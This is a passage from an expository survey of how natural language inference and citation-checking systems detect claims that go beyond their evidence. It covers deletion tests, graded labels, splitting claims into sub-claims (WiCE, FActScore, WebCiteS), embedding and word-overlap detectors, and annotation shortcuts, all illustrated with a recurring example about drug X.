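Among missing phrases, the models noticed dates most often, with 63% accuracy, followed by numbers. They did worst on adverbs, at 21%, and next worst on subordinate clauses. One FEVER claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still establishes that he revised the screenplay, but the claim is stronger than its source. A missing adverb like this resembles an overstatement of strength, while a missing date is closer to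 an added detail.

The researchers also swapped the evidence for that of another claim, choosing the passage with the most words in common. Models trained on FEVER recognised 82% to 85% of these swaps. The scores aren't directly comparable with those for deletions, because the swapped test contains only insufficient evidence. Still, they are consistent with Thorne and colleagues' results, where models recognised a passage about something else more easily than a passage with a piece missing.

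Passages with deletions can also serve as training data. For each model, the researchers added those that the other two models had classified as insufficient, so they needed no new human labels. On the deletion test, BERT's F1 score, averaged over the labels, rose from 58 to 75 out of 100 for HoVer, and RoBERTa's rose from 59 to 70 for FEVER. Performance on the original tests also improved slightly.

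RoBERTa still missed some gaps in the evidence after the extra training. One claim was that a theory's developers included "a man knighted in the year 1920". Deleting the year left evidence only that William Henry Bragg "was knighted", yet RoBERTa still classified the claim as supported. It may have used the year from its earlier training, or it may just have matched "knighted" with "knighted".

### Labels with degrees

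Three projects replaced the neutral label, or the single correct label, with a finer measure. Two asked people how likely a hypothesis is, and the third counted how many people chose each label.

*Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (Zhang, Duh and colleagues, 2016) used a five-point scale: very likely, likely, plausible, technically possible and impossible. For example, if Sam bought a new clock, it is very likely that the clock runs. If friends go swimming in the ocean, it is impossible that the ocean is carbonated. The dataset has 39,093 pairs, including about 3,000 from SNLI, and each pair's label is the median of three workers' answers. Workers mostly rated the SNLI entailments very likely, the neutral pairs plausible, and the contradictions impossible or technically possible.

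Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, asked for a probability instead. Workers moved a slider to show how likely a hypothesis was to be true given the premise, and the researchers averaged two or three answers for each of 61,597 SNLI pairs. Neutral pairs turned out to vary enormously. The premise "A man is singing into a microphone" has five neutral hypotheses in the dataset:

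| Neutral hypothesis | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

Workers rated entailed hypotheses 93% likely on average, neutral ones 43% and contradictions 2%, but the ranges overlap, so some neutral hypotheses were rated likelier than some entailed ones. For example, "The kid is playing in a baseball game" is labeled in SNLI as entailed by a boy hitting a ball with a bat, but workers rated it only 78% likely.

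A BERT model trained on the probabilities came fairly close to human performance. Its predictions correlated with the workers' averages at 0.63, compared with 0.70 for new ratings from other workers. But it could be badly wrong, as when it gave a 72% chance that a race car sitting in the pits was going fast, while people put the chance near zero. The model had apparently learned to associate race cars with speed without accounting for where the car was.

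Such a probability differs from the confidence score of an ordinary classifier, though the two are easy to confuse. Zhang, Duh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin flip. "A person flips a coin" does not entail "That flip comes up heads", so a good entailment classifier should give entailment a probability near 0, even though the coin has an even chance of landing heads. A score of 0.9 from such a classifier indicates fairly high confidence that the evidence supports the whole claim, not that the claim is 90% likely or that the evidence supports nine-tenths of it.

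In the third project, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) measured disagreement by collecting 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. They deliberately picked contested pairs, on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. To rule out carelessness, they removed workers who kept missing easy pairs. With 100 votes, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. The changed labels make up 4% and 5% of the full sets from which the pairs came, so most of the original labels probably hold up.

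### Likelihood, coverage and agreement

One of these contested pairs shows how three different quantities can all look like a "degree of support". The premise is a caption describing a woman in a tan top and jeans sitting on a bench and wearing headphones. The hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music."

| Quantity | Question | Value for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Given the caption, how probable is the claim? | Perhaps 90% |
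| Coverage | How much of the claim does the caption establish? | One part of two |
| Agreement | How many people choose the same label? | 93 of 100 chose neutral |

The likelihood is assumed, since Nie and colleagues didn't ask for one, but most people who wear headphones on a bench are probably listening to music. The coverage is a count of the parts of the claim that the caption establishes. The caption establishes that there is a woman, but not that she is listening to music, since she could be listening to a podcast or have the sound off. The agreement comes from actual annotations, and the new ones reversed the original label. Three of the first five annotators had chosen entailment, but only 7 of the 100 new ones did.

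So the claim can be 90% likely, and nearly everyone can agree on its label, while the evidence supports only part of it. More evidence of the same kind might still leave the rest unsupported. If the caption added that the woman was tapping her foot, the likelihood would rise and more people might choose entailment, but the caption still wouldn't state that she was listening to music. With enough such evidence, a reasonable reader would accept the inference anyway, but people differ about how much is enough.

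Likelihood and coverage can also move in opposite directions. "A man performs a song" and the sentence about the national anthem both include the singing man from their premise. Adding "on a Tuesday in March" to a long, well-supported sentence about him would barely lower the share of its parts that the premise covers, but would make the sentence much less likely to be true.

Agreement among annotators is also a separate matter. Another premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. Nie and colleagues measure such splits by their entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of votes for each label. With logarithms to base 2, the parachute pair has an entropy of 1 and the headphones pair 0.37, while a unanimous vote would give 0. An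 even split means that people read the pair in two ways, not that the claim is half supported or has a 50% chance of being true.

Coverage is the quantity that matters for checking citations. Likelihood is a particularly bad substitute because claims that go beyond their evidence tend to be plausible. A detector trained to predict how likely people find a claim would probably give a high score to the heart attack half of the drug X answer. None of the three graded datasets measures coverage, and a detector has to divide the claim into parts to measure it.

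### Disagreement and current models

Recent studies of NLI look more closely at why annotators disagree. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts the reasons that annotators gave for their labels in two datasets into eight categories. The largest, "absence of mention", covers cases where the hypothesis mentions something the premise doesn't, and accounts for about two-fifths of the reasons in each dataset. It resembles added detail, the most common kind of overreach counted in medical answers.

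Part of the disagreement comes from the texts. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that a sentence can have two legitimate readings, each with its own label, and that a system should spell out the readings before it labels them. Some also comes from the annotators. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that individual annotators use the three labels in different proportions, so some may require stronger evidence before choosing entailment. A 60–40 vote could reflect either cause, and neither indicates how much of the claim lacks support.

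People also find it hard to classify how evidence falls short. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, the two annotators agreed on whether evidence was insufficient in about 95% of cases (kappa 0.74), but agreed on the type of insufficiency only 55% of the time (kappa 0.36). The types included evidence that is only broadly on topic and evidence that covers part of the claim. A dataset that split the neutral class into these types would need clearer rules than that study used, or labels on smaller units than whole claims.

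In 2020, Nie and colleagues found that the best models were nearly perfect on pairs with high human agreement and barely better than guessing on pairs with low agreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews studies in which large language models partly reproduce the spread of human labels, though how closely they do so varies from model to model. Neutral can also still be the hardest label for models to identify. *Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested a small model that compares the grammatical structure of sentences. It correctly identified 65% of the neutral pairs, 79% of the entailments and 81% of the contradictions.

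General language models can do much better without any special training. Qiu and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and it recognised 96% of their 54 hard cases. Some of that score came from overusing the label, since the model answered "not enough info" for 45% of all the test claims when the true share was about 35%. Further training on placeholder evidence cut its recognition of the hard cases to 1%. Training on a balanced mixture gave 86%, but the model then used the label about as often as it should and was much better at spotting refuted claims. The strongest models now available are far larger, so these results are better evidence about training data than about the limits of current judges.

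*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to answer a question instead of declining when the text they were given wasn't sufficient. It also reports on the second AVeriTeC shared task, in which systems check real-world claims against evidence from the web. No system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. The systems had to find the evidence as well as judge it, so some of the failures may have come from the search.

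## Splitting a claim and checking its parts

Researchers marked children's science answers piece by piece before large language models existed. Teachers need to know which points a pupil has missed, and a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show that.

Nielsen, Becker and Ward (2008), in *TAC 2008 CLEAR RTE System Report*, describe a collection of about 15,400 answers by pupils in grades 3 to 6 to 287 questions. For each question, the researchers broke the reference answer, which is the one the teacher hopes for, into facets, roughly its smallest units of meaning. One reference answer explains that a brass ring would not stick to a nail "because the ring is not iron". Its five facets are that the ring is brass, that it doesn't stick, that something doesn't stick to the nail, that the ring isn't iron, and that the ring doesn't stick because it isn't iron. Annotators labelled whether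 a pupil's answer expressed each facet. The reference answer therefore serves as the claim, and the pupil's answer as the evidence.

People can make such fine judgements fairly consistently. Nielsen, Ward and Martin (2009), in *Recognizing entailment in intelligent tutoring systems*, report that annotators agreed on 86.2% of the labels (kappa 0.73). Their software was 75.5% accurate on familiar subjects and 68.8% accurate on new ones.

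The 2008 system was also entered in a general entailment challenge. The researchers examined 100 text pairs that it had correctly classified as not entailed. In 92 of them, at least one facet lacked support, and the system could identify such a facet about 90% of the time. It was much worse at detecting that something was missing, recognising only 42.8% of all the non-entailed pairs.

Levy, Zesch and colleagues (2013), in *Recognizing Partial Textual Entailment*, used a simpler kind of facet, a pair of related words. Partial textual entailment is the task of deciding whether a text entails one component of a hypothesis. In their example, the reference answer is "the main job of muscles is to move bones", and a pupil writes that muscles generate movement in the body. The pupil's answer expresses the facet linking muscles with moving, but not the one linking moving with bones.

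Their detector accepted a facet if both its words appeared in the pupil's answer, or if measures of word meaning and grammatical structure both indicated a match. Its F1 score was 0.77 to 0.82, depending on how familiar the questions were, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for matching words alone.

Levy and colleagues then marked an answer correct if it expressed every facet. Even with human labels for the facets, these marks reached an F1 of only 0.84 to 0.90, so judging every part correctly doesn't guarantee the right verdict on the whole. Teachers sometimes accepted an answer that left out a minor facet, and the dataset's creators had discarded a few facets that turned out to matter.

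### The procedure, applied to drug X

Current detectors usually use a language model to split a claim. The answer about drug X, which adds a claim about heart attacks to a result about glucose, would go through five steps.

1. Split the claim. The pieces are "lowers fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes" and "reduces heart attacks".
2. Make each piece readable alone. The second piece needs a subject and probably a population: "Drug X reduces heart attacks in adults with type 2 diabetes." Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, do the same with an answer about genetically modified food, where "They deserve to know what they are eating" becomes a sentence about consumers.
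3. Find evidence for each sub-claim. The trial's result is evidence for the first. The source has nothing on heart attacks.
4. Judge each sub-claim. The first has full support, if the reader accepts one trial as enough for a general statement, and the second has none.
5. Combine the verdicts. One supported part and one unsupported part make the answer partially supported.

Partly supported sentences are common. *PropSegmEnt* (2022), a dataset that labels the separate propositions in a sentence, compares sentences with related documents from Wikipedia and the news. A document entailed only part of a sentence three times as often as it entailed all of it, so a detector that recognises only complete entailment would miss three-quarters of the sentences with some support.

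### WiCE: Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite

Kamoi and colleagues built the WiCE dataset from existing Wikipedia sentences rather than claims written for a test. The evidence for each claim is the web page or pages it cites, and averages about 120 sentences. GPT-3.5 split each claim into three sub-claims on average, following six worked examples and the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts."

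Crowd workers checked how 700 claims had been split into sub-claims. For 92.3% of the claims, the sub-claims covered everything in the original, and 97.7% of the sub-claims represented their part of it faithfully. Errors in coverage or faithfulness affected 8.6% of the claims. The researchers corrected these by hand because the claims were to serve as development and test data.

Workers then labelled each sub-claim as supported, partially supported or not supported, and listed the sentences in the cited page that supported it. In partially supported sub-claims, they also marked the words that the page did not back, which made up about a quarter of the text. If GPT-3.5 had not split the sentence about drug X, they would have marked "and reduces heart attacks".

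Nobody labelled the whole claims. A rule derived their labels from the parts: a claim is supported if all its sub-claims are, not supported if none of them has any support, and partially supported in every other case. The development set has these shares:

| Unit | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claims | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Sub-claims | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

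Whole claims are fully supported less often than their individual parts because one weak part is enough to rule out full support. If support for each part were independent of support for the others, only about 17% of three-part claims would be fully supported (0.558 cubed). The actual figure is nearly twice that, so supported parts tend to occur together.

These shares describe a set of harder claims, not Wikipedia in general. The researchers removed claims that GPT-3.5 left whole or split into more than six parts, as well as claims for which an older model had labeled every part as entailed. This left 16.3% of the claims.

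Kamoi and colleagues tested whether splitting helps a detector by running the same models on whole claims and on sub-claims. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen supported claim higher than a randomly chosen claim without full support. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%. T5-Large and T5-3B are a smaller and a larger version of the same language model, and ANLI is another inference dataset.

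| Model | Training data | Whole claims | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | ANLI | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| T5-3B | ANLI | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| T5-3B | WiCE | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| T5-3B | ANLI and WiCE | 88.2% | 89.7% |

Splitting helped in all four cases, but the best model gained only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Results on other datasets were similar. On the 500 longest claims in VitaminC, the smaller model improved from 80.2% to 87.2%. On long paraphrase pairs, the larger model fell from 89.5% to 88.8%.

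Some of the gain from splitting may come from how the models read the evidence. They couldn't take in a whole web page, so the researchers cut each page into chunks, scored the claim against each chunk, and kept the highest score. A whole claim scored well only if a single chunk supported all of it, whereas its sub-claims could each be supported by a different chunk. A current model that reads the entire page might gain less from splitting.

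The detector's scores for the parts must also be combined into one score for the claim. Suppose it gives the glucose part of the drug X answer 0.95 and the heart attack part 0.05. The average is 0.50, which hides the low score. The minimum is 0.05, but Kamoi and colleagues found the minimum too sensitive to a single mistake by the splitter or the detector. They used the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest score without ignoring the others. In this example it is 2 / (1/0.95 + 1/0.05), or about 0.10.

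They also gave GPT-4 the relevant evidence sentences for 100 claims and 100 sub-claims, and asked whether each had full support. It was right about 92% of the sub-claims but only 77% of the whole claims. People were right about 94% of the sub-claims and 92% of the whole claims, though they judged whole claims by labelling the parts and combining the labels.

### Shares, sources and citations inside a sentence

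WiCE's rule gives the same label to a claim with one supported part in six and a claim with five in six. *FActScore* (2023), a measure for long answers, uses the share of supported parts instead. For an answer *y*,

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

An atomic fact is a short statement containing one piece of information. The one-sentence answer about drug X contains two atomic facts, one of which is supported, so it scores 0.5. A system's score is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers.

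*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, all facts count equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. The facts are small partly to avoid "subjective partial support labels". In WiCE, 18% of the sub-claims still had only partial support, so splitting seems to reduce the need for such labels without removing it. Equal weights are also questionable, because a false statement about the length of a trial would lower an answer's score as much as one about heart attacks.

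*FActScore* acknowledges that the formula does not penalize omissions. An answer that said only that someone had tested drug X against placebo would score 1.

When there are several sources, splitting a claim can show which source supports which part. For *WebCiteS*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected about 7,000 summaries of Chinese web search results, with citations that people had added or corrected. One example is the sentence that sowing before rain helps seeds germinate because the soil is moist. Its two sub-claims are that sowing before rain makes use of moist soil and that moist soil helps germination. The sentence cites the second and fourth search results, which together don't support all of it. All five results together do, so the model had the evidence but cited the wrong pages.

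A detector that tests only whether a page entails the complete sentence misses pages that support only part of it. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a small model to split sentences into sub-claims, and had their detector accept a page if it entailed any sub-claim and didn't contradict the sentence. In a test on human-written citations, recognising partial support in this way let the detector find 82.3% of the correct citations, up from 73.4%. The share of its own citations that were correct stayed at 81.7%.

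Another option is to put each citation directly after the words it supports. *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations* (Cao and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that names four guest singers on a Gojira record. One article supports the first three names and another supports the fourth. If both citations come at the end of the sentence, a reader has to open both articles to check any one name. Putting one citation after the third name and the other after the fourth shows the reader which article to check. In the answer about drug X, a citation after "type 2 diabetes" and none after "heart attacks" would show that only the diabetes part has a source.

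Wikipedia's editors often cite this way, and 85% of a random sample of 100,000 articles had at least one citation inside a sentence. Language models rarely did; GPT-4's best setup produced about one such citation for every four sentences. Further training on Wikipedia paragraphs increased the number of such citations from 0.12 to 0.72 per sentence in the small model Vicuna-7B, but its score for how well sources supported the cited facts rose only from 27.5 to 29.0 out of 100.

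Hirsch and colleagues let the reader highlight part of an answer and get back the matching words in the source. This leaves the reader less text to check, but it doesn't test whether the source supports the highlighted words. If the language model repeatedly returns words that are not in the source, the method gives the sentence's original citation instead, or all the source documents if there is no citation.

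### Lost links and missing context

Splitting can also hide an overreach. Suppose an AI system writes, "Drug X reduces heart attacks by lowering glucose," and a second, larger trial has found fewer heart attacks among people taking the drug. A splitter might produce two sub-claims, "Drug X lowers glucose" and "Drug X reduces heart attacks", and each now has full support. But neither trial shows that the lower glucose prevented the heart attacks, since the drug might protect the heart in some other way. Neither sub-claim includes the causal link expressed by the word "by", so WiCE's rule would label a partially supported claim as fully supported.

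Comparisons can fail in the same way. "Drug X lowers glucose more than drug Y" might become "Drug X lowers glucose" and "Drug Y lowers glucose". Two separate placebo-controlled trials could support both statements without showing which drug lowers glucose more.

In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting a claim catches a decisive word but loses a link between its parts. The example has two versions of a claim about APOE4, a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's disease. Both say that APOE4 increases the production of one protein and a chemical change in another. One continues with "delaying" the degeneration of certain neurons, and the other with "causing" it. The benchmark labels one version supported and the other refuted, but a detector that read them whole accepted both. When the degeneration was in its own sub-claim, the detector accepted one and rejected the other.

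However, the sub-claim is only that APOE4 causes (or delays) the degeneration. The original sentence can also mean that the protein changes do so. Evidence that APOE4 harms neurons through a different mechanism would support the sub-claim, but not that reading of the original.

One remedy, as the brass ring's fifth facet suggests, is to make the link a separate sub-claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs the splitting model to rewrite the sentence so that it stands alone, identify the relationships in it, and then split it. A second prompt checks whether the sub-claims still express those relationships. For the heart attack sentence, the list would need a third item: "Drug X reduces heart attacks because it lowers glucose."

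Missing context causes detectors to reject supported claims and accept unsupported ones. If a splitter drops "in adults with type 2 diabetes" from the glucose result, the sub-claim covers everyone, and a strict detector will report an overreach that the answer never made. The opposite error occurred in the 2008 entailment challenge, where one text mentioned the supermodel Carla Bruni's marriage to the French President and the hypothesis was that Bruni is the French President. The text contains nearly all the words in the hypothesis, and Nielsen and colleagues give the pair as an example of the errors that come from ignoring the context of words.

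Putting the context back can be hard. One WiCE claim begins "The fresco is of figures", and a reader would need a long description to know which fresco it means. Adding that description to every sub-claim would undo much of the simplification and leave more for the evidence to support. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, "his views on presidential power" becomes "Brett Kavanaugh's views on presidential power". The name comes from another sentence, so the method may have to check that sentence's sources too.

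Kamoi and colleagues found that giving a detector the text around a claim didn't improve its verdicts. They suspect this was because the cited pages were already about the right fresco or person. When a search engine supplies the pages, the detector is more likely to check a sub-claim that refers only to "the fresco" against evidence about a different fresco.

### How the cut changes the score

A share of supported facts depends on how finely the splitter cuts. Take a longer answer about the same trial:

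> In a 12-week, placebo-controlled trial of 80 adults with type 2 diabetes, drug X lowered fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL and reduced heart attacks.

The source supports everything except the heart attacks. Three ways of cutting the sentence give three scores.

| Cut | Sub-claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| By finding | The glucose result with its trial details; the effect on heart attacks | 1 of 2 | 50% |
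| By detail | The trial lasted 12 weeks; it used a placebo; it had 80 participants; they were adults with type 2 diabetes; glucose fell by 15 mg/dL; heart attacks fell | 5 of 6 | 83% |

Every row uses the same answer and source. If a developer accepted answers with a score of at least 80%, this answer would pass when split into the smallest parts. A system could also raise its score by adding easily supported details, such as the number of participants, to an unsupported claim.

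Kamoi and colleagues' harmonic mean only partly solves the problem. If each supported part gets 0.95 and the unsupported one gets 0.05, the claim's score rises from about 0.10 with two parts to 0.24 with six. WiCE's three labels are steadier, because both finer splits give "partially supported", but they don't show how much support is missing.

Comparisons between studies are therefore risky unless they split claims the same way. WiCE averages 3.0 sub-claims per sentence, and WebCiteS averages 1.62. Their sentences also differ in language and length, but the same share of supported parts would still mean something different in each. Deng and colleagues also warn that they can't guarantee their splitter separates every fact, and that a missed split can hide partial support.

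### When splitting helps

Studies of splitting have produced conflicting results. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that the outcome depends on whether each sub-claim comes with its own evidence and whether its verdict is reliable.

They tested this on 399 complex rumours that people had posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. A language model split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students labelled each one true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The model Qwen3-14B then decided whether each rumour was true or false. The researchers varied what it received along with the rumour:

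| Evidence | Verdicts on the sub-claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, with no splitting | None | 0.564 |
| All the articles, repeated for each sub-claim | None | 0.581 |
| Only the matching sentences for each sub-claim | None | 0.549 |
| All the articles, repeated | Human | 0.587 |
| Only the matching sentences | Human | 0.627 |
| All the articles, repeated | Qwen3-14B's own | 0.434 |
| Only the matching sentences | Qwen3-14B's own | 0.596 |

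The clearest improvement came from giving the model matching sentences and human verdicts on each part of the claim. This is a best case, because the model was told the right answer for every part. Matching sentences without verdicts did slightly worse than not splitting the claim. When the verdicts came from a model and were often wrong, they did less harm if matching sentences were included, while repeating all the articles made the result much worse.

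The researchers also tried splitting on two other fact-checking datasets, with repeated evidence and no verdicts. F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and from 0.737 to 0.725 on COVID-Fact, where the difference could be chance.

Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a checker does less harm by answering "unverified" than by guessing wrongly. This is plausible, but their results are weak evidence for it. A second, smaller model answered "unverified" for 35% of the sub-claims, compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B. With matching sentences, the smaller model's verdicts led to an F1 of 0.584, and Qwen3-14B's led to 0.596.

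The study is about whether rumours are true, and the researchers left out rumours that were unverified as a whole. A rumour with one confirmed part and one unverified part had to count as either true or false, so the F1 scores don't measure how well splitting a claim detects partial support. The finding about evidence probably still applies, because judging support also requires finding the right passage for each part.

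Checking sub-claims against evidence can be difficult even when people wrote the claims. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* uses GPT-4o-mini to split 1,485 articles about notable people into sub-claims, nearly 50,000 from the introductions and 100,000 from the main text. The model also selects up to three sentences of evidence for each sub-claim and scores how well they support it. On 160 sub-claims, its scores agreed with the researchers' scores about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. That agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

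In the development set, 26.5% of sub-claims from the main text had no support in the sources that their sentences cited. Introductions usually rely on the main text instead of their own citations, and 19.3% of their sub-claims had no support in the main text. Birth dates and places were frequent examples. Most sub-claims scored close to full support or none, so the middle category was fairly small.

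The 26.5% is not an error rate for Wikipedia, because the researchers could check only sources that were freely available online, and many articles rely on books or paywalled pages. Articles about people may also differ from those on other subjects. Still, the figure shows that Wikipedia editors, like AI systems, sometimes cite sources that don't cover everything in a sentence.

When a sub-claim needed more than one sentence of evidence, those sentences were on average about 9 sentences apart in the cited sources, and 15 apart when the evidence for an introduction was in the main text. Every measure of search quality fell by more than ten points with each additional sentence a search method had to find. Some editors also cite a source only once, at the start of a paragraph, or collect several citations in its last sentence, which makes the search harder because the evidence for a sub-claim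 may be in a source that its own sentence doesn't cite.

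## Why a shared topic misleads detectors

A claim that goes beyond its source usually stays on the same subject and repeats many of the source's words. This overlap helps a search engine find evidence, but a page can share a claim's subject, names and wording without establishing the claim. Detectors ranging from programs that count shared words to language-model judges have treated this overlap as support.

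### Counting shared words

One of the oldest ways to compare two texts is to calculate what share of the words in one also appear in the other. The table shows this share for five claims about drug X, each compared with the one-sentence source on the 12-week trial. The second claim is a new paraphrase, and the other four are the versions of the answer compared earlier.

| Claim | Support | Words also in the source |
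|---|---|---|
| In a 12-week trial, drug X lowered fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL against placebo in adults with type 2 diabetes. | Full | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| In one study of diabetic patients, drug X cut blood sugar after fasting more than a dummy pill did. | Full | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Drug X lowers fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes and reduces heart attacks. | Partial | 13 of 18 (72%) |
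| Drug X reduces heart attacks in adults with type 2 diabetes. | None | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| In the trial, drug X did not lower fasting glucose against placebo. | None: the source contradicts it | 8 of 12 (67%) |

The source fully supports the paraphrase, since a placebo is a dummy pill and fasting glucose is blood sugar after fasting, but the paraphrase scores far below the other claims. A detector would need a threshold of 32% or less to accept it, and would then accept the other four too, including the claim that the source contradicts. The claim about heart attacks alone even scores slightly higher than the partly supported one, because it is short and most of its words describe the patients. Treating "lowers" and "lowered" as the same word widens the gap between the paraphrase and the partly supported claim, because it raises the partly supported claim to 78% and leaves the paraphrase's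 score unchanged.

Researchers still use word-overlap scores to judge grounding. *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about cities from YouTube comments. An answer counts as grounded if it scores at least 0.15 on ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap, against the retrieved comments. In three runs, the share of grounded answers was 10%, 25% and 35%, although the retrieval was stable. Some of that variation may come only from the chatbot phrasing its answers differently each time.

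### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, *u* and *v*, is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Embeddings handle paraphrase better than word overlap does, because "glucose" and "blood sugar" end up close together. But like word overlap, they give a high score to texts that share a topic but say different things, such as a claim about what drug X does for the heart and a source about what it does for glucose. And since one list of numbers has to represent a whole text, adding or changing a few words may barely change the list.

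In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grants for former Fulbright scholars are identical except that one has "may be available" and the other has "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026), software had to extract the hypotheses tested in papers. For one paper, a human annotator recorded the hypothesis that an alternative option would exert a competing, covert influence on participants. The software's version was about how people respond to political conspiracy statements, and it added several other ideas. The two versions still had a similarity score of 0.875, just under the cut-off of 0.89. That cut-off was the best the researchers could find, and it gave an F1 score of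 only 0.72.

In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) compared Wikipedia sentences with short statements. In a pilot with 48 sentences, similarity was between 0.68 and 0.71 whether or not the statement expressed part of the sentence.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) is the largest recent test of such detectors. Its main detector combined the cosine similarity of embeddings, an entailment probability from an NLI model, and a word-by-word comparison. Sinha set the threshold on each dataset so that the detector caught about 95% of the bad answers, then counted how many good answers it flagged.

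| Dataset | Bad answers | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 with factual errors | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by six models in answers, summaries and descriptions of data | 88% |
| HaluEval | Plausible wrong answers by ChatGPT | 100% |

The swapped answers averaged 0.49 and the good ones 0.11 on a scale where higher scores mean less similarity to the source, so the detector could separate them perfectly. On HaluEval, the corresponding averages were 0.33 and 0.30. Sinha read 30 HaluEval examples and classed 87% of the errors as subtle rewordings or inferences that seem to follow from the source, such as overgeneralised statements.

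Embeddings alone, whether from a small open model or from OpenAI, also flagged every good answer in HaluEval. A pair of NLI models flagged 57% of them. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, flagged only 7%, but it caught 67% of the bad answers instead of 95%. Sinha estimates that embeddings tuned to catch 67% of the bad answers would still flag about 78% of the good ones.

Some of these figures are rough. The 50%, for example, is a share of only about 20 accurate WikiBio biographies. The datasets also mix contradictions with additions, so the scores don't show how the detectors would do on partly supported claims alone.

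Embeddings are still a good way to find evidence. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), which checks whether research ideas have appeared before, uses them only to select the most similar earlier claims. A language-model judge then grades each one on a five-point scale, with separate grades for a shared topic and for partial coverage.

### Classifiers that learn shortcuts

A classifier trained on labelled pairs of texts learns whatever separates the labels in its training data. It could learn to compare what the two texts establish, but in the early NLI datasets there were often easier ways to separate the labels.

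Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, demonstrated this by training a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. That should be impossible, because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Yet the classifier was right for 67% of the pairs in SNLI and about 53% in MultiNLI, compared with roughly 35% for always choosing the most common label.

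The clues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write something that might be true, they often added an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a superlative ("first", "favorite") or a purpose or cause. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample neutral caption has puppies running "to catch a stick". Neutral hypotheses were also longer. Half of all hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer.

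These words reflect how people embellish captions, and they don't reliably indicate missing evidence. The partly supported claim that drug X lowers glucose and reduces heart attacks contains none of them, while a fully supported sentence might well contain "first" or "because".

Gururangan and colleagues then checked how much such clues helped full NLI models, which are given the premise. They divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the premise-blind classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three models was right on 93.4% of SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% of its hard ones. On MultiNLI, its scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which classifiers without the premise did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

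Other shortcuts use the premise, but only its words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test built around three of them.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis made from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
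| Accept any complete clause or phrase from the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

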